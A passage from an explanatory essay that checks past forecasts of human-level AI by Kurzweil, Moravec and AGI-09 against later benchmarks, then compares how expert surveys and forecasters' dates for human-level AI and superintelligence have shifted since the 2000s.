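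Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He had 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement.

| Rating | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | About 50% |
| Number of ratings | 531 | 3,078 |

The percentages are shares of all ratings, so volunteers who rated more statements had more influence on the results. For 2009, weighting every volunteer equally changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, 30% favourable and 57% unfavourable, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's first report of the results. Armstrong and colleagues gave this group less weight because its part of the exercise was less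 rigorous.

Whether 42% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed because many of the statements were specific, such as the prediction that people would link idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the power of a human brain. Other statements were easy. Kurzweil predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so the prediction counted as half right.

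Nobody scored a comparable set of other people's predictions from 1999, which would have been the best test. Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed several well-known futurists and found only 7% of Kurzweil's predictions accurate, using a strict standard and a different list taken from Wikipedia. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%.

Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. Five predictions were false according to every volunteer who rated them, including one about phone calls with three-dimensional images and another about a convincing artificial sense of touch. The two best-rated predictions were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a major political issue despite strong encryption.

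Kurzweil did better on software. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough to match his account only in the previous few years, and that most people would not have expected them from the trends of 1999. Kurzweil also expected neural networks to be widely used, when many researchers had given up on them. This matters for his 2029 forecast because passing the Turing test depends mainly on software.

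Some readers suggested that Kurzweil predicted the right events but got the dates wrong. If he was ten years too early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, and his date for the Turing test would move from 2029 to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, those dates would be 2039 and 2059. But no single correction fits all of his predictions, because language models already pass for human in fifteen-minute chats, while hardly anyone makes phone calls in three dimensions.

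Many of his predictions were also about what people would choose to do, which is harder to foresee than what they will be able to do. He expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote by 2019. People had the technology but didn't want to use it that much until the 2020 pandemic. His Turing-test forecast has less of this problem because it requires only one machine that can pass.

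### Why Kurzweil gave himself 86%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, about twice the volunteers' figure. In an earlier count, he had found 108 predictions and put 102 of them in those two groups.

He reached this score partly by reading his predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted desk printers and noted that many chips contained several processors.

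Kurzweil also interpreted the word "common" generously when he stood by his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. The science journalist John Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that they were a niche product. One market survey projected that, outside computer memory, they would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market even by 2015.

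Rennie also argued that these loose readings make a prediction too easy to satisfy. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would embed them in their clothes and surroundings. If smartphones and tablets count, the prediction had already come true when he made it, because both had been on sale for several years.

Kurzweil's generous readings probably explain much of the gap between the two counts, but a smaller part could have more innocent causes. Some volunteers may not have known about products that few people used. The two counts also divided the text differently. If four statements all depend on one technology that never arrived, a volunteer records four failures where Kurzweil might record one.

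Kurzweil had expected a supercomputer capable of 2 × 10^16 operations a second by 2009, and he defended the prediction by pointing to an IBM machine due to start work in 2012. He then applied the same reasoning to his bet with Kapor about 2029. In a film he was making, an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepted that Kapor would win the money in that case, but said that his own vision would still be "essentially correct".

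He has a point, because critics who thought such a machine was centuries away would have been much further off than he was. But a forecast of 2029 that still counts as right if the machine arrives in 2033 is less precise than the one he made in public. Anyone planning around his date would need to add several years of uncertainty that he didn't state.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust Kurzweil's exponential trends more than his personal judgement. That was reasonable in 2014, but the price of computing later fell much less than it would have on his trend. He also extended trends that were weaker than he claimed. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year annually within a decade. Luu found that the annual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

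### Moravec's robots are late

Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots. His book *Robot* (1999) spaced them ten years apart, and his *Scientific American* article gave the computing power each would need.

| Generation | Due | Computing power | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, like a lizard | 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Almost any simple chore, if someone has written a program for it |
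| Second, like a mouse | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Learning from success and failure on the job |
| Third, like a monkey | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth, like a human | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Abstract reasoning and generalisation |

Moravec was right about the simpler machines he expected before the first generation. In 1999 he described a vacuum cleaner that would fit under furniture, learn its way around a home, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. iRobot released its first Roomba in 2002, and by 2018 it was selling a model that did all of this. Moravec also expected self-driving trucks in factories and warehouses. He co-founded a company, Seegrid, to build them, and in 2004 he wrote that its vehicles had about the brainpower of a guppy. Seegrid still sells such trucks.

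Moravec's first generation, a person-sized robot for all simple chores, is at least sixteen years late. The closest products are humanoid robots such as NEO, a $20,000 model for the home. The company 1X began taking orders for it in October 2025, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. NEO isn't yet what Moravec described, because it would need a 1X employee to control it remotely for chores it couldn't do itself.

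A lack of computing power can't explain the delay. Moravec estimated that a home computer could do about 10,000 MIPS by around 2008, twice what his first generation of robots needed. Home computers reached his figure for a human brain in the early 2020s. A robot can now have what he considered human computing speed and still be less useful around the house than the lizard-level robots he forecast as the first generation. This is the clearest evidence against his method of dating abilities by hardware, though his date for a robot with a human mind is still fourteen years away.

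Some features of Moravec's later robot generations have also arrived before the first generation is complete. Engineers routinely train walking robots in simulation, which he expected of the third generation. He imagined asking a third-generation robot why there were candles on the table and being told that its owner liked candlelit dinners. A current language model can give a similar explanation from a photograph of the table, but getting a robot to lay the table reliably in an unfamiliar house is much harder.

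### A child's school work and a Nobel Prize

The AGI-09 respondents gave 2030 as their median date for a machine that could solve problems as well as a third-grader. If a written test is enough, machines reached that level about seven years early, by 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve 92% of a standard set of school arithmetic problems. One respondent had warned that a machine might pass such a test without having a child's intelligence, and GPT-4 fits that description.

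How quickly a child works out something new might be a better test of the child's intelligence. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, an AI system plays simple games it has never seen, without being told the rules or the aim. People can solve essentially all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the conditions.

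Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains the difference. Under the standard conditions, Astra lost its internal reasoning after every move, which allows fair comparison between different companies' models. For the higher score, Astra could keep that reasoning between moves, and it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

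The higher score is better for comparing Astra with people, who also remember what they have just tried, and the lower one is better for comparing it with its rivals. ARC Prize has said that even a score of 99.9% doesn't prove that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

The AGI-09 median for Nobel-quality science was 2045. The best evidence that machines are ahead of schedule comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to be extremely hard for AI. OpenAI also says that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems. But every problem in the test has an answer that somebody already knows. A scientist also has to choose a question worth asking, often without knowing whether it has an answer.

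Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Predicting those shapes was Nobel-quality work, but people chose the problem and designed the program specifically for it. Whether AlphaFold meets the AGI-09 milestone depends on how much of the scientist's job the machine must do.

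Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the job. They gave AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) the central question of a good research paper that was still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answer in training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The unpublished paper's authors then graded the agents' work.

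Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. There were only two cases, the authors may have preferred their own approach, and the agents were older than Astra.

METR, a Californian organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness later in the year. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that need judgement. One was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored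 philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has an answer key, so the results depend on the taste of the human judges, though much real research also depends on human taste.

METR has also compared the cost of AI research with the cost of people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that a person needed about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. Most of that time went on ideas that didn't work.

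Six AI models then tried to improve on an already very fast version, each with up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. The models gave better value than people only on small budgets, at most about $3,300. That figure is rough, because METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The contest's organiser thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, though many were not very original.

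None of this amounts to superintelligence, because machines far exceed people only in some fields, such as chess and predicting protein shapes, and not in nearly all. Good's argument that machines would design better machines has some new support. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At that rate, a year's progress would take six months, which is still much slower than the explosion Good had in mind.

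### From thirty seconds to a working week

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the results up to February 2026. For Astra, the source is *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a news report about the November update.

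| Model | Released | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The latest figures are much less certain than the early ones. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show its limits. METR added longer tasks before it tested Astra, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable. Growth has still been rapid, since even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is 75 times the figure for GPT-4.

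Success half the time is also a low standard for most work. Tasks have to be far shorter for models to meet METR's 80% standard. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a task length of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Moravec wrote in 1999 that industrial customers had routinely rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner. He thought a robot had to run for at least six months without trouble to satisfy them.

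The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI in their own offices, he found that it handled much shorter tasks there than would be expected from METR's chart. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend had predicted. Naam thinks this is because testers choose neat tasks with clear answers, while real work is messy.

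Naam's evidence is important because it comes from real jobs, but it reflects people's habits as well as the machines' abilities. An engineer might give an AI system an hour's work at a time because that much is easy to check, even if the system could do a day's work. He also had almost no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

### Is parity close, or are the hardest parts missing?

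People who think parity is close can extend the trend in task lengths, which Faisal reports are doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from a working week to a working year of about fifty weeks takes between five and six doublings, so machines would reach year-long tasks around the middle of 2028. Weaker skills are improving too. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests using a computer as an office worker would, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

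The opposite reading starts from the fact that much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning. A model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works when a computer can check the answers, but it works poorly for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Training robots this way is also difficult, because each attempt in the real world takes time and may break something.

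The history of driverless cars shows how long the last part of a problem can take. In 1995 Navlab V, a car from Moravec's institute, crossed the United States and steered itself for more than 95% of the way, while people worked the pedals. Waymo opened a passenger service without human drivers to the general public only in 2020, 25 years later.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to other tasks. The success of language models supports those who expect it to, because training on text produced common sense that nobody had programmed. The research experiments of 2026 are evidence against it, since agents that were excellent at engineering still failed at the open-ended part of the research. But those experiments are few and recent, while METR's trend has lasted for years. The experiments are good evidence that something is missing in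 2026, but they don't show whether supplying it will take two years or twenty.

Most forecasters of the 2000s gave one date for human-level AI and did not expect its different abilities to arrive so far apart. The AGI-09 researchers came closest to expecting this, because they disagreed about the order of the milestones. Even they paid little attention to physical skills, and all but a few thought AGI probably wouldn't need robotics. By late 2026 Astra could solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, but it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step office procedures. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but few people who could solve those mathematics problems would find the office work harder.

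With abilities this uneven, the date of parity depends largely on the definition. Under OpenAI's charter, a system is AGI if it works largely on its own and does most economically valuable work better than people, so it could qualify without being able to cook a meal. According to Business Standard, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people may look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, though OpenAI has not formally claimed this.

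Kurzweil's standard in Scientific American, the "full range" of human abilities from musical talent to physical movement, is much stricter. A machine can't meet it until its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then it would probably be far better than people at mathematics, programming and much else. By this definition, human-level AI and superintelligence could arrive at almost the same time.

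## How have expert dates moved since the 2000s?

Experts' dates for human-level AI have moved much closer to 2030, though the largest surveys still put it later than that. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By December 2024 that date had moved to 2042, with almost all of the change coming after the summer of 2022. But the date depends heavily on how the question is worded. When the December 2024 survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2098.

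### Most professions or every task

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. To avoid terms that might put people off, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", they asked about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

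| Group | Replies | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median is as early as 2040 largely because respondents from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies and had the earliest median. The other groups' medians were all within two years of 2050. The choice between median and mean mattered even more than the mix of respondents. They could choose any year up to 5000, and the very late answers pulled the mean to 2081, four decades after the median.

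In 2016 AI Impacts began a series of surveys that did not rely on people who attend AGI conferences. Grace and her team wrote to researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Their definition was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061.

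The date was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but the definition, the respondents and the way answers were combined had all changed, so the gap doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic. AI Impacts turned each person's answers into a probability curve and averaged the curves, which gives people who expect a very long wait more influence than a median does. Levermore (2023), who analysed the survey's shorter-range forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, puts the survey's median at 2056.

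A 2018 survey at three AI conferences shows how much a stricter definition can change the date. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), respondents estimated when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid for. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% of them within 50 years (by 2068). Respondents at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences, as AGI researchers had in the older surveys.

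### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

Grace's team asked other respondents a second version of the main question, about when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The team called this "full automation of labor". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results up to 2023. AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the survey's forecast dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

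| Survey | Replies | 50% year, every task | Years ahead | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

For 2022, AI Impacts' first report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, has 2059 instead of 2060.

In every survey, the occupation date has been between 56 and 104 years later than the task date. The two should be close together, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they point out that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants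 and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job first may have led them to give a later date for all jobs, though nobody has tested this.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance within set periods, such as 20 or 50 years. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023.

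2042 is therefore not a date on which AI researchers agree. The change over time is more reliable than any one date, because the questions stayed much the same. Since 2022, the task date has moved about 18 years earlier and the occupation date 66 years earlier.

### Is human-level AI always equally far off?

In 2016 the researchers expected human-level AI in 45 years. In December 2024 they gave a date of 2042, whereas a constant 45-year wait would have put it in 2069. Between 2016 and 2022 their date hardly moved, so the wait shrank by about as much time as had passed. It then fell from 37 years to 18 in under three years. The saying that human-level AI is always the same distance away fits the occupation question better, because that date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, but it has since come forward too.

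The AGI-09 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2040, 31 years ahead. The wait predicted in December 2024 was 13 years shorter, so the predicted year was nearly the same. Differences between the surveys should have made the later respondents more cautious. Most of the AGI-09 respondents were trying to build AGI, and they were predicting success in a conversation, while the 2024 respondents had published in machine learning generally and were predicting machines that beat people at every task. If the same kind of people had answered the same question both times, the wait would probably have fallen by more than 13 years, but nobody can say by how much.

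The only survey that went back to the same people found a move in the other direction, toward later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey of a new group, whose 50% year for human-level AI was 2060, and of some of the respondents from 2016. The 2016 respondents' date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so their wait had grown by about 11 years in three. There were few of them, and the change could easily be due to chance. Still, it leaves some doubt about whether the later fall in expert dates came entirely from researchers changing their minds. Many people entered the field after 2019, and newcomers who expect faster progress could account for part of it.

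The choice of conferences probably explains little of the shift in dates. AI Impacts sampled two publication venues in 2016 and 2022 and six in 2023 and 2024, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. The low response rate is a bigger concern. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. If company researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, a fuller sample would have given a date earlier than 2042.

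The respondents' views on nearer events changed much less than their views on distant ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved earlier by one year on average, while the predicted date for machines being able to do every task moved earlier by 13 years. A forecaster who decides that progress will be one and a half times as fast as she had expected would make both changes, cutting one year from a three-year wait and 13 from a 39-year wait. The larger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers overreacted to ChatGPT, although the survey can't rule that out.

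### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2061, but the 2016 survey also asked when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks. Respondents gave the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Levermore checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years later. He allowed a year for the laboratory to do the work, so he looked at which tasks the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

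The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that laboratories had achieved ten. He was unsure about several and thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. The researchers had been about right on the overall pace of progress.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. They had given eight tasks at least an even chance by Levermore's deadline, but laboratories had achieved only four. The other four were folding laundry as well as a person, winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, and beating beginners at Atari games after twenty minutes of practice. Laboratories had also achieved six tasks that the median researcher had given an even chance only by 2026, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Levermore judged that AI had gone faster than expected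 in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each task and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected the waits to be one and a half times shorter.

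A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because ten of the 32 tasks succeeded, and a person who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21 without knowing how the tasks differed. That person would have needed to know the overall success rate beforehand, though, and the researchers did get that right. Levermore's method also made their score slightly worse, because he rounded most of their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given.

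The researchers' forecast for mathematics looks worse. In 2016 the median respondent thought AI would need 35 years, until 2051, to have an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for American and Canadian students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year by then, but the forecast was still probably about 25 years too late.

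The researchers were right about the average pace over six years, which is some reason to take their longer forecasts seriously. It isn't a strong one, because human-level AI is a much bigger step from existing work than a task like transcribing speech. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over several decades.

### Who expects it by about 2030?

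Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In an interview with the *Observer* that June, he described human-level intelligence as matching the most skilled people in a field, and said AI would do this in most respects by 2029. He allowed a few more years for some abilities, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. Researchers' dates in the AI Impacts surveys have moved closer to his 2029 date, from 32 years later in 2016 to 13 years later in December 2024.

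The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, companies build superintelligence around the end of 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives his own dates in *My AI Opinions*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

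| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: an easier Turing test, school mathematics, a language puzzle and a video game | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | AI matches the most skilled people in most respects | By 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |
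| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: a long Turing test, expert questions, programming and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |

Except for Kurzweil's, these dates are medians or 50% years, or something close to them. The Cybernews range is where the middle respondent falls.

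The definitions explain part of the spread. Metaculus forecasters expect "general" AI about four years after the "weakly general" kind, partly because the general kind needs a robot to build the model car. Alexander requires AI to do only 90% of knowledge work, so it can meet his standard while still being useless at the hardest tenth. A single year can also hide a lot of uncertainty. Alexander puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If the probability rises evenly between the first two dates, the chance by 2030 is a little over one in three.

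Alexander relies mainly on METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He thinks AI is in some sense already clever enough for most office work but lacks reliability, the ability to act on its own and an awareness of its situation, all of which seem to him to be improving at a similar rate. Progress could be faster if AI speeds up AI research, or slower if computing power runs short around 2028 or if improvement becomes harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. He admits that nobody knows how fast AI could improve itself. He considers the AI Futures Project's model of this among the best, but says that even the project has little confidence in the result.

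Kokotajlo's date has moved later. In November 2025 he said that events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027* and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He and Alexander worked on the same scenario, so their dates shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

The Cybernews poll is the most surprising, because its respondents were researchers rather than professional optimists about AGI. According to Playtech, 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five. Two-thirds therefore thought AGI had arrived or expected it by the autumn of 2031. But 52% also said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. They either expected the breakthrough very soon or had not thought hard about whether their answers were consistent. Although the poll is nearly two years more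 recent than the AI Impacts surveys, it is much weaker evidence, because it had only 103 respondents and there is no way of knowing how they differ from those who didn't take part.

That delay is one reason respondents to the AI Impacts surveys put less probability on 2030. The latest survey was in December 2024, when AI agents could do very little by themselves. Its definition also required machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones, and robots have lagged behind. Even so, respondents in 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 16% by 2030 if the probability rises evenly between those dates.

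The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their date of 2050 in April and May 2026, so old information can't explain why it is so late. Their standard is high, since AI has to outdo most professionals in every desk job. The date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the 50% year would be later. Yet an earlier result from the same panel seems much less cautious. *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days or weeks. A reader replied that this misreports the experts' answers, so the 23% figure is doubtful.

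Few experts expect Vinge's event, an intelligence greater than ours, by 2030. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. In 2023 the median answers to a similar question were 10% and 60%. Someone who accepted both Kurzweil's date of 2029 and these probabilities would still think superintelligence by 2030 very unlikely.

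Some experts have since become more alarmed. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year", because AI is speeding up research and could start a runaway loop. The claim has no probability attached, so it can't be compared with a year given a 50% chance, but the date is still much earlier than the typical respondent to any of these surveys would have considered likely.
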